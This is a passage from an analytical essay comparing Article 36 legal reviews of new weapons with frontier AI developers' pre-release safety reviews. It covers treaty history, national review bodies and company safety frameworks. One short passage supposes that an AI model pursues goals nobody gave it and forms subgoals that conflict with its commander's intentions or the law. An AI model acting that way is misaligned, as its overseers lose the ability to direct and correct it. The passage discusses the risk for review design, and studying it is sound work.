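# Legal reviews of new weapons as a model for reviewing frontier AI before release

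## Article 36 and the review of AI models before release

Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' protections for people caught up in war. It requires a state to determine, before fielding a new weapon, whether international law would forbid the weapon's use. Lawyers call this a weapons review or an Article 36 review. A government department typically conducts the review in private, on a weapon its own government wants.

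Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, do something similar. Before a release, they test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decide whether their safeguards are strong enough for public release. At first only the companies' own policies called for this, but laws in Europe and California now do too. In both practices, the organisation that wants the product also judges it, largely on evidence it holds itself. States have reviewed their own weapons this way for almost fifty years, and their record gives some idea of where self-review works and where it fails.

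### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that has joined the Protocol to determine, for any new weapon, means or method of warfare, "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. The phrase "some or all circumstances" matters because a weapon can be lawful against one target and unlawful against another. According to the 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, the aim is to prevent the use of weapons whose use would always be illegal and to restrict those whose use would sometimes be illegal.

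The drafters left the key terms undefined, and states and scholars still argue over them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out the usual reading. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that picks out possible targets for human analysts. A method of warfare is how forces use a weapon or a means, for instance by sending drones in swarms.

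The duty applies at four stages: study, development, acquisition and adoption. Study begins when a state examines a possible weapon or pays someone else to, whether through a contract with a private company or a research grant to a university. Surveillance software that a government is developing for its police reaches this stage once officials see a military use for it. Buchan thinks an early review can be fairly light, and expects a more intensive one when the project moves into development. Acquisition covers purchases and other transfers, and the buying state has to reach its own view, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded. Adoption is when the weapon enters service, and a review at that point can be short if the earlier ones were thorough.

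A company that builds a weapon for the open market has no duty under Article 36 at any of these stages. A state's duty arises only when it looks at the product, perhaps to decide on an export licence or a purchase. The same holds for a company that builds a general-purpose AI model, and Article 36 does not apply unless a government studies the model for military use.

### Where the rule came from

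Governments had agreed to give up particular weapons long before 1977. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, they renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, because these would needlessly worsen soldiers' wounds or make death inevitable (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*). The ICRC's *St. Petersburg Declaration* calls this the first formal renunciation of an inhumane weapon.

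Scholars disagree about whether the Declaration also contained a duty to review new weapons. Buchan believes it did. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, compared 13 earlier instruments on weapons with Article 36 and concluded that none resembles it. The 1868 wording seems to support her view. Its closing paragraph refers to future improvements in armaments, but it provides for a joint understanding among the parties and does not require any state to examine its own arsenal.

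Jevglevskaja thinks the predecessor of Article 36 may well be Germany's internal rules on the conduct of war, which were in force from 1961 and required weapons development to respect existing law. Germany and the United Kingdom were the main states behind the article at the conference that negotiated the Protocol from 1974 to 1977, although the official records contain no clear evidence of anyone's motives. The conference adopted the Protocol on 8 June 1977. According to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, it entered into force on 7 December 1978.

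### Whom it binds

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but observers know of fewer than 20 that conduct weapons reviews. The United States and Israel conduct reviews even though they are not parties. Goussac and Liivoja explain in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that both countries do this under national policy and do not concede that they are legally obliged to. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. American policy is also narrower than the treaty, since it covers weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general. Israel has praised reviews as the best way to make sure that a state uses only lawful means, but has not called them a duty.

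Some lawyers derive a duty of review for these states from Article 1 common to all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges governments to respect the law of war and to ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state which fields military AI without checking its legality has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. They add that this basis suits AI better than Article 36 does, because it is not confined to weapons or to the period before use. Buchan accepts that the common article requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but denies that it reproduces Article 36, which applies earlier, from the study stage, and covers other bodies of law, such as human rights law.

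### The rules a weapon has to meet

Most of the law applied in a weapons review is international humanitarian law, which limits how warring parties may fight and which weapons they may use. Four of its ideas recur throughout the literature on Article 36.

Distinction means that attackers must direct attacks at military objectives, not at civilians. Buchan borrows an example to show how much depends on context. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling probably breaks the rule, but she probably does not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood. A weapon fails the rule by its nature if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or contain its effects.

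Proportionality applies when an attack on a legitimate target is also likely to harm civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law sets no numerical threshold for this, so when Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the rule into a formula in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, they had to pick a minimum ratio of advantage to harm. They picked 15 and noted that no court has adopted it.

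The duty to take precautions in attack applies in addition to the proportionality rule, so a commander must do everything feasible to reduce the expected harm even when it is not excessive.

The ban on unnecessary suffering protects soldiers rather than civilians, and it dates back to the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. No general rule bans incendiary weapons, but using them against people can cause unnecessary suffering and violate the ban. The issue does not arise when the target is an empty vehicle. Buchan therefore thinks a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

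Proportionality and precautions depend heavily on what a commander knows at the time, which a ministry lawyer reviewing the weapon years earlier cannot know. The ICRC guide accepts this. The reviewer's job is to judge whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations, and to attach conditions to the approval where the weapon makes compliance harder.

### How a developer reviews its own model

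Reviewing AI models before release is a much newer practice. In September 2023 companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. The policies differ considerably in detail but are similar enough to show what a typical review involves.

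The review begins with capability tests. The developer chooses a few possible causes of catastrophe, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and measures how much the model could help someone with each. Anthropic, for example, studied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks and how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Seven of the twelve policies commit the developer to drawing out the model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

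Next the company compares the results with thresholds it wrote beforehand. The OpenAI policy in METR's comparison sets two such thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the "Critical" level if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Nine of the twelve policies contain thresholds of this kind. A weapons reviewer, by contrast, applies law that the reviewing department cannot change by itself.

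A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if safeguards are in place. One kind protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The other restricts who can use the dangerous abilities or changes how the model responds to requests for them. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level.

Of the twelve policies, nine describe conditions under which the company would withhold a model from release, and eight describe conditions under which it would halt development. Each company decides for itself whether those conditions apply. All twelve policies also allow the company to revise them. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, adding regular risk reports and, for high-risk cases, review by outside experts, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

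Last, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised this kind of public reporting, but they do not always provide it when they release a model. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused its AI division of breaking the promise because key safety information was missing at release, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

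### The rules around developer-run review

By December 2026 several sets of rules surround these company policies, some binding and some not:

- The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and its code of practice commits signatories to measurable tiers of risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.
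- California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework.
- New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, takes effect in 2027.
- Testing by government institutes before release is voluntary, in the United States according to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, and in Britain according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.
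- The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

California turned a practice that companies had invented for themselves into a legal duty, much as Article 36 may have done with Germany's internal rules. American federal law still has a gap. Sexton objected that two proposals in Congress, under which licensed private auditors would have checked developers' safety claims, would not have required anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Article 36 does require a state to decide whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, though the state makes that decision alone.

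### Earlier proposals to link Article 36 and AI

Lawyers have written a good deal about Article 36 and military AI. Nobody seems to have proposed the article as a model for how developers should review general-purpose AI before release, though a few authors have come close. The case for or against the comparison therefore has to come from the record of weapons reviews and AI reviews themselves.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object to American rules that single out AI models by the amount of computing power behind them. They prefer the approach of humanitarian law, in which a tool's effects and foreseeable use matter more than its physical form, and they cite Article 36 reviews as an example. They want a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to do the testing instead of developers. They would also keep the evaluators independent of the companies, because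 they argue that firms that grade themselves will end up defining security to suit their own interests.

Nayak and colleagues make a proposal closer to the treaty. They want states to conduct Article 36 reviews of every autonomous cyber weapon, with at least one independent expert on AI governance on the panel, and to deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready for operations. Their proposal covers weapons that states deploy, so it would not apply to the public release of a general-purpose model.

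In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) think AI companies' release decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Drawing on arms control and scientists' traditions of self-restraint, they propose a standing forum in which developers, governments and weapons experts would agree on limits early. Their proposal does not include legal review.

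The closest parallel is a set of contract terms that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drafted for the company before he resigned and published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. He left after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Under his terms, a government customer that wanted AI for targeting would have to show the company its legal analysis of the planned use. Turner compares this to the Pentagon's "Article 36" process, though the comparison is loose because the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy and not under the treaty. A panel of senior staff would assess the analysis and advise the company's leaders, but could not block the contract. The company would therefore check a government's legal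 reasoning, but the terms would not change how it reviews its own models. Turner proposed that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, lead the panel, but recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Dean did not champion the plan.

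## What a review must decide and how that question fits a general-purpose model

Lawyers who review a weapon work through a short series of questions in a set order. The ICRC guide by Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) puts specific bans before general ones. Buchan starts one step earlier, with whether Article 36 covers the item at all. Some governments finish with their own policy, as Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, found when they asked nine of them about their procedures. Put together, a full review answers four questions:

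1. Is the item a new weapon, means or method of warfare?
2. Does a specific rule of international law ban or restrict it?
3. Would its use break a general rule, above all the ban on unnecessary suffering or the ban on indiscriminate attacks?
4. Does the state's own policy add limits that the law does not require?

### From definition to policy

Whether something counts as a weapon depends partly on the country. Germany includes any object that is suitable for killing, injuring or destroying, even if nobody designed it for that. The Netherlands has no strict definitions and reviews any instrument meant to cause harm. In Belgium, the head of the defence ministry's legal department can decide that a device is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare, in which case the review committee does not examine it. "New" means new to the state, so a rifle that other armies have used for decades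 still needs a review when a country first buys it.

Governments have also exempted whole classes of weapon from review. When Britain joined the Protocol, it entered a reservation that the new rules would not apply to nuclear weapons, so British reviewers never examine them.

A lawyer can check a new weapon against a list of specific bans, which covers poison, biological weapons, chemical weapons, bullets that expand in the body and lasers built to blind. Some bans on the list bind every state through customary law, while others, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, bind only the states that signed up. A review can end at once if the weapon is on the list, but according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the German authorities find that legal grounds alone settle only a few cases. Neither AI systems nor cyber weapons are on the list, as Vestner and Borgesano point out in the Lieber Institute's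 *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

If no specific ban applies, the reviewer applies the general rules, chiefly those on unnecessary suffering and distinction. The Protocol also bans weapons expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. American lawyers combine the specific and general bans by asking whether the intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class.

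Under the ICRC guide, if no existing rule covers a weapon, the reviewer should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a phrase from a provision called the Martens clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. Buchan notes that if it could, it would severely constrain weapons that pick out human targets autonomously. He thinks state practice does not support that reading, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

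The last consideration is policy. The Dutch commission considers possible bad publicity as well as the law. Norway's checklist includes ethical concerns, the identity of the manufacturer and any trouble the weapon might cause when Norwegian troops fight beside allies with different legal obligations. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials have to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, on top of the legal review. A 2008 American policy required that, after 2018, no more than 1 per cent of the small bombs scattered by cluster munitions fail to explode. Governments set such limits themselves and can change them. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that American policymakers periodically adapt theirs to new circumstances.

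### "Some or all circumstances" and expected use

Article 36 asks whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so most weapons don't get a plain yes or no. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues quote, explains the phrase with two cases. Poison is unlawful however a soldier uses it. A force can aim a precise weapon at soldiers or civilians, and the law forbids using it to attack civilians but doesn't forbid the weapon itself. The commentary also says a state has to assess only a weapon's "normal or expected use", not every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon in a way the law forbids.

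The armed forces specify the weapon's expected use. The German review group requires a statement of what the weapon is for, along with a technical description and an account of its actual effects. Under the ICRC guide, reviewers also look at military doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement, which are the orders on when soldiers may use force. This assumes that the buyer has a purpose for the weapon and commands the people who will use it. If a soldier later misuses the weapon, other parts of the law apply, including military discipline and war crimes trials.

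To show how a test result becomes a limit on use, Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that selects and attacks targets according to criteria programmed in advance. In tests, it tells combatants from civilians accurately when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather.

The vehicle is plainly a weapon, and no specific rule bans it. A machine gun does not cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense. The vehicle is also not indiscriminate by nature, since it can single out combatants under some conditions. Where it cannot do so reliably, sending it out would risk breaking the rule of distinction. The law would therefore prohibit its use in some circumstances.

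Buchan's reviewer approves the vehicle and gives commanders a checklist for deploying it only where it can comply with the law. Following the ICRC guide, the armed forces would write these limits into the vehicle's operating procedures or the rules of engagement. In Australia, the standard wording for such a result is that use of the weapon is generally lawful subject to listed "employment considerations".

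The checklist works because a commander can observe speed, ground and weather, and can order the vehicle to stay in its shelter. It also requires tests that cover the conditions that matter. Buchan's vehicle did well when all three conditions were good and badly when all three were bad, but those tests don't show how it performs on a calm day at high speed. A careful reviewer would therefore approve its use only when all three conditions are good. When developers cannot explain or predict an AI system's behaviour well enough, Buchan would have the reviewer demand stricter limits, such as purely defensive use or direct human control at all times. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

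### Where software falls

Software makes the definition harder to apply because most of it injures nobody directly, a problem that first arose with cyber tools. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls on states to review cyber means of warfare. Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reports that many have begun to do so. In her view, software that gathers intelligence doesn't need review unless it can also switch to active disruption. Vestner and Borgesano also exclude tools that a state intends to use below the threshold of armed conflict. They say a program that attacks everyone who visits a certain website, combatant or not, would fail under the general rules because it is indiscriminate.

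Some software is reviewed as part of a larger weapon. The Dutch and Swiss governments hold that the review of a missile system should cover a targeting sensor installed in it. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon because it detects and intercepts an incoming rocket in one continuous process.

Decision-support systems, which inform a human decision without carrying it out, have caused more disagreement. Buchan draws on press and human rights reports to examine three that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender combined data from many sources to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Gospel did the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracked people to their homes. Human analysts checked the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers made the final decisions.

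Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare because they directly affect a force's ability to attack by helping it find whom and what to target. In his view, it makes no difference that a human makes the final decision. His definition excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Because Where's Daddy? finds people at home, he thinks a review should warn commanders of the danger of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate before each strike.

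The ICRC reaches a similar result through different reasoning. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the ICRC regards a decision-support system as a means of warfare if the system forms part of a weapons platform, and as a method of warfare if it influences how forces use their weapons. They add that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

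Klonowska wants to drop the focus on weapons altogether and review "technologies of warfare". Her example is facial recognition software that began as a civilian product and now compares faces from a drone's camera with a database of suspected terrorists. If it misidentifies some women, and soldiers rely on it, the result can be an unlawful attack even though the software never fires anything. She proposes four criteria for deciding whether such an item needs a review:

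- Its use could break international law.
- It is integral to military decisions such as targeting.
- It turns raw information into something commanders can act on, as target recognition does and a plain video feed does not.
- The armed forces intend to use it in fighting.

The last three criteria work quite well for sorting software. The first is awkward because a reviewer must judge an item's legality to decide whether it needs a legal review.

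American policy does not cover means of warfare, so software needs a review only if it counts as a weapon or part of a weapon system. The Army's definition of a weapon system, as Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded it in 2017, includes only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A program like Gospel would fall outside that definition, although a military lawyer might still advise on how to use it. Germany is more flexible. It considers dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, case by case and may review one if its intended use clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare. This test depends on use rather than design, so it could cover a language model.

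### Language models in military hands

Armed forces now buy general-purpose models directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon has not published a full list of uses, but Anthropic has mentioned intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, writes that American forces reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them and evaluate whether attacking them would be legal.

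No weapons review of a general-purpose language model appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none took place, since governments rarely publish their reviews. Under the American definitions, the Pentagon may not have needed a review. Under Buchan's definition, a model is a means of warfare when it proposes targets but not when it summarises maintenance records, even if the same model does both.

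The contracts make the expected use even harder to identify. The Pentagon reportedly asked Anthropic and other companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Google accepted similar terms, which give it no veto over lawful government decisions, according to a Fudan University analysis that relays press reports. A reviewer can learn little from such wording, because the review is meant to determine which purposes are lawful.

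One solution is to review each use separately. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) makes the general case that regulators and scholars should assess particular AI systems and their uses rather than AI as a whole. An army could approve a model for translating captured documents, then hold a new review before anyone uses it to rank targets. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes how much the uses can differ. A generative model might produce artificial training images for a weapon's sensors, turn a commander's spoken order into a plan for a robot, or estimate the civilian harm from a strike. Each use would raise different legal questions.

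The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who sets the conditions for using a model. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued the following month. In a weapons review, the state sets conditions on its own forces' use of a weapon, and the manufacturer has no say. Anthropic was trying to set conditions as the supplier, which Article 36 neither provides for nor rules out.

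### The same questions applied to a public release

Article 36 does not govern a company that releases a model to the public, so this example is hypothetical. A developer is about to release a model that writes software, answers questions about biology and interprets images. A reviewer treats the release like a weapon entering service and works through the four questions.

The review would normally end at the definition of a weapon, because the developer does not intend the model for warfare and even Germany's flexible test for dual-use systems requires a clear contribution to the conduct of war. If the reviewer continued anyway, the bans on specific weapons would not help much. International law bans biological weapons, but none of these bans covers a program that could explain how to make one.

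The general rules fit no better. In law, "indiscriminate" refers to whom an attack strikes, not to who can obtain the tool, so a model is not indiscriminate merely because it gives the same help to a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. The rule against unnecessary suffering is equally hard to apply to a program whose output is text.

That leaves policy, which here means the developer's own frontier safety framework. Law sets most of the limits a weapon is reviewed against, and policy adds a few, but a developer-run review of a general-purpose model has to take nearly all of its limits from the framework.

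The restriction to expected use causes a deeper problem because, if adopted unchanged, it would exclude deliberate misuse, the main subject of an AI review. People expect to use the model for essays, computer code and advice, and a reviewer who looked only at those uses would find little to object to. The dangers that developers test for most often, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, nearly all involve deliberate misuse.

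There are good reasons for the difference. An army knows and trains the soldiers who carry its rifles and can punish them, whereas a developer that opens its model to the public knows little about most of its users and has no command over them. With enough users, some attempts at misuse are close to certain, and one could argue that they are part of the expected use. The ICRC guide gives this reading some support, since it has reviewers also consider a weapon's "foreseeable effects". Still, the commentary excludes misuse to keep the review finite, limiting it to how a force expects to use the weapon. An AI review that includes misuse needs a different limit, and developers set one by concentrating on a few catastrophic outcomes.

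A model may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The weapons standard suits this danger better than it suits malicious use, because the harm arises in normal use. Boulanin raises the same concern about weapons that contain generative AI. Their developers would have to make sure that the weapons do not form subgoals that conflict with the commander's intentions or the law. A weapons reviewer would have to consider this failure even under the strictest reading of "normal or expected use".

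A review of an AI model can also attach conditions to approval, but they take a different form. The reviewer of Buchan's armed vehicle can tell a commander to keep it off rough ground. A developer can write a usage policy but has no chain of command to enforce it, so the developer also builds conditions into the product, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use certain abilities. Unlike the vehicle's restrictions, which deal with weather and terrain, these safeguards have to work against people who are trying to defeat them.

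### Who writes the standard

The department that reviews a weapon cannot change the law by itself, but governments can choose which treaties to join and can enter reservations, as Britain did for nuclear weapons. Once a state accepts a rule, though, its weapons lawyers must apply it, and the rule can become stricter against their wishes. Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again when its legal obligations change. Norway and Britain also try to anticipate future law, partly to avoid paying for a weapon that they may soon have to give up.

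Developers write most of their own thresholds. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

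Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, restructured the policy. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, moves the old safety levels to an appendix, and covers commitments that relate to competitors in another appendix. GovAI calls the new version substantially updated and traces the elements of the original policy only as far as version 2.2, which suggests that Anthropic dropped or rewrote the promise to pause. The regular risk reports and outside reviews introduced in version 3.0 give outsiders more to examine, but they do not commit Anthropic to stopping.

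Anthropic's announcement (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework and said the company was keeping what had worked, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists versions 3.1 to 3.4 between April and July, bringing the total to five versions in less than five months. The company publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions.

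Frequent revision is reasonable because nobody in 2023 knew exactly which abilities would prove dangerous or how to measure them, and a company stuck with a badly drawn threshold might spend its effort on the wrong risk. Anthropic has said since at least version 2.2 that its approach should be "iterative". But the company that revises the thresholds also wants to release the next model. Its commercial reason to find fault with a threshold is strongest when a model is about to cross it, which is also when the threshold matters most. A defence ministry that wants a banned weapon has a similar motive, but it would have to persuade its government to leave a treaty, and leaving would not free the state from customary law.

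Some limits on weapons also rest on policy alone. The Pentagon could rewrite its 1 per cent limit on unexploded bomblets much as Anthropic can rewrite a threshold. Without that limit, the ban on indiscriminate attacks would still apply to cluster munitions, but an AI threshold often has no such rule behind it.

### Whether a review can supply its own norms

Goussac and Liivoja argue that a legal review is a procedure and cannot create the standards it applies. It helps a state comply with its existing duties, but because each country conducts its reviews alone, it does not lead states to a shared understanding of those duties. The hardest questions about military AI are about what the law should be, such as how much human involvement to require and which uses to prohibit. In their view, a national review cannot settle those questions, however well lawyers conduct it.

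The argument applies more strongly to reviews run by developers. A defence ministry that sets up a weapons review can draw on treaties and customary rules dating back to 1868. A developer that copied the ministry's procedure would have far fewer outside rules to apply, and would have to set its own thresholds where those rules are missing.

One reply is that AI law has begun to supply some of the missing rules. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in the European Union, California and New York. If so, reviews did help to produce norms, though indirectly, and legislatures made the final rules. Goussac and Liivoja allow for this, since they think weapons reviews build practical experience and technical understanding that any informed debate about new rules will need.

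States had banned exploding bullets, poison gas and biological weapons before Article 36 required them to check new weapons against the bans. With AI, company practice came before the law, so California's statute requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide how much risk is too much. A developer that loosened a threshold and then followed the looser version would still seem to be following its framework. The European code of practice goes somewhat further, with measurable tiers of risk.

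## Who carries out the review

Article 36 puts the duty on the state but does not specify who conducts the review. Buchan thinks a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official can each conduct a valid review. Even a commander in the field could do it with a legal adviser, though probably not for AI, because they may lack the technical knowledge and access to people who have it. The reviewer has to know all the international law that binds the state and understand the weapon well enough to apply it.

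In the ICRC guide, Lawand and colleagues read Article 36 as requiring a formal procedure, with a standing mechanism ready to review any new weapon. But Jevglevskaja concludes in *Interpretation of Article 36* (2021), a chapter of her book on weapons review, that the law does not require a permanent body, although a state that regularly develops or buys weapons needs some coherent way of examining them.

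### Six national systems

Governments have set up quite different bodies to review new weapons. The table compares six, based mainly on answers that national authorities gave Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017.

| Country | Reviewers | Who chooses them | Whom they report to | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission of six, created in 2002 | The ministry's legal director appoints the chair, and the head of the military medical service appoints the doctor; the rest hold set posts | Chief of defence | Lawyers, military advisers on treaties and technology, a doctor |
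| Germany | Steering group, created in 2015 | Directorates of the defence ministry send representatives | The ministry's legal directorate | Lawyers, with staff from policy, equipment, planning and operations |
| Netherlands | Advisory commission, created in 1978, and a working group | Members sit by virtue of their office | Minister of defence | Senior officers, lawyers, policy and procurement officials, a doctor |
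| Sweden | Delegation, created in 1974 | The government | The government | Lawyers, doctors, officers, weapons engineers |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence think tank | The three armed services supply them | The defence ministry | Lawyers, who consult other experts |
| United States | Lawyers in each military department | The department buying the weapon | The same department | Lawyers, who consult other experts |

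All six permanent members of the Belgian commission work for the defence ministry, and the experts responsible for the weapon's programme join them for the review. The commission normally needs a unanimous vote. If it cannot reach one, its advice sets out the different opinions, and the legal director adds their own view before passing the file to the chief of defence.

The legal directorate leads Germany's steering group, and the ministry's other directorates send different representatives depending on the weapon. These representatives mainly help the lawyers find the right experts, but they can also propose projects for review.

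The Dutch system has three stages. When an armed service wants a weapon, a working group under the deputy director of legal affairs investigates it. The group includes members from the navy, army, air force and military police. It sends a draft opinion to the advisory commission, chaired by the chief of defence. The commission submits the approved opinion to the minister, who decides. Both bodies work by consensus, so a representative of the service that wants the weapon has to agree to the working group's draft.

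Sweden set up its delegation after criticising some of the weapons used in the Vietnam War. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002), in *New wars, new weapons?*, call it the first independent body with the job of deciding whether weapons are lawful. It can review a weapon on its own initiative, including weapons for the police and coastguard. By 2017 it was conducting two or three reviews a year.

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, part of the armed forces' joint command, carries out British reviews. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes a legal team with members from the navy, army and air force, all qualified barristers or solicitors on tours of about three years. One of them follows a project from early on and drafts the review. The procurement team then checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, a second lawyer goes over the draft, and both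 lawyers sign. When the legal team decides that an item such as a radio falls outside Article 36, it records the reasons in a "non-review".

In November 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence closed a scientific committee that advised it on the medical effects of less-lethal weapons. The ministry said in a statement that it did so because it no longer needed the committee.

In the United States, the Army, Navy and Air Force each review the weapons they buy, with no central reviewing body. Each department's Judge Advocate General, its most senior military lawyer, oversees its reviews. Daoust and colleagues report that this office may consult the Pentagon's general counsel or the State Department on hard legal questions. The lawyers support the purchasing process but do not run it.

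The American requirement appears unchanged, since Buchan still describes it in 2026 as Pentagon policy. But in February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force, the officers responsible for their departments' reviews.

### How far this is self-review

In every one of the six countries except Sweden, the reviewers work inside the ministry that wants the weapon. Lawand and colleagues found the same pattern in 2006, when six states had published a review procedure and the defence ministry had set it up in all but Sweden. Their guide lists a practical advantage of this arrangement, which is that the ministry also issues the instructions for handling weapons and can turn a reviewer's conditions into orders. The guide also says the reviewing body must be able to work impartially, but does not explain how to achieve that when the reviewer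 and the buyer work for the same ministry.

The conflict of interest is clearest in the Netherlands, where the chief of defence commands the forces that asked for the weapon and also chairs the commission that judges it. The head of the procurement organisation is a member of the commission. In the United States, the reviewer works for the department that buys the weapon. Norway moved closer to this model in 1998, when a new directive placed the evaluation within the armed forces. Its committee was originally meant to report directly to the defence department.

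British reviewers are somewhat more independent. They sit outside the chains of command of the three services, so an admiral who wants a missile cannot give orders to the lawyer reviewing it. But they are serving officers, and their next posting after three years will probably be in the same armed forces.

Even the Swedish delegation is less independent than its status suggests. When Daoust and colleagues described it, defence ministry officials chaired it and acted as its secretariat. In 2017 its weapons engineers came from Sweden's weapons procurement and defence research agencies. Its independence comes more from who appoints its members and whom they report to than from who they are. It is hard to say whether this makes its findings stricter, since there seems to be no public comparison with those of ministry lawyers elsewhere.

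Still, the team developing or buying a weapon does not have the final say on whether it is lawful in any of the six systems. The ministry also has a financial reason to want an honest answer, because money spent on an unlawful weapon is wasted. The British document cites avoiding this waste as a benefit of involving lawyers early. No national system provides a check from outside the state, and SIPRI (2015) describes the reviews as national procedures beyond any international oversight.

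### Why a buyer has to reach its own view

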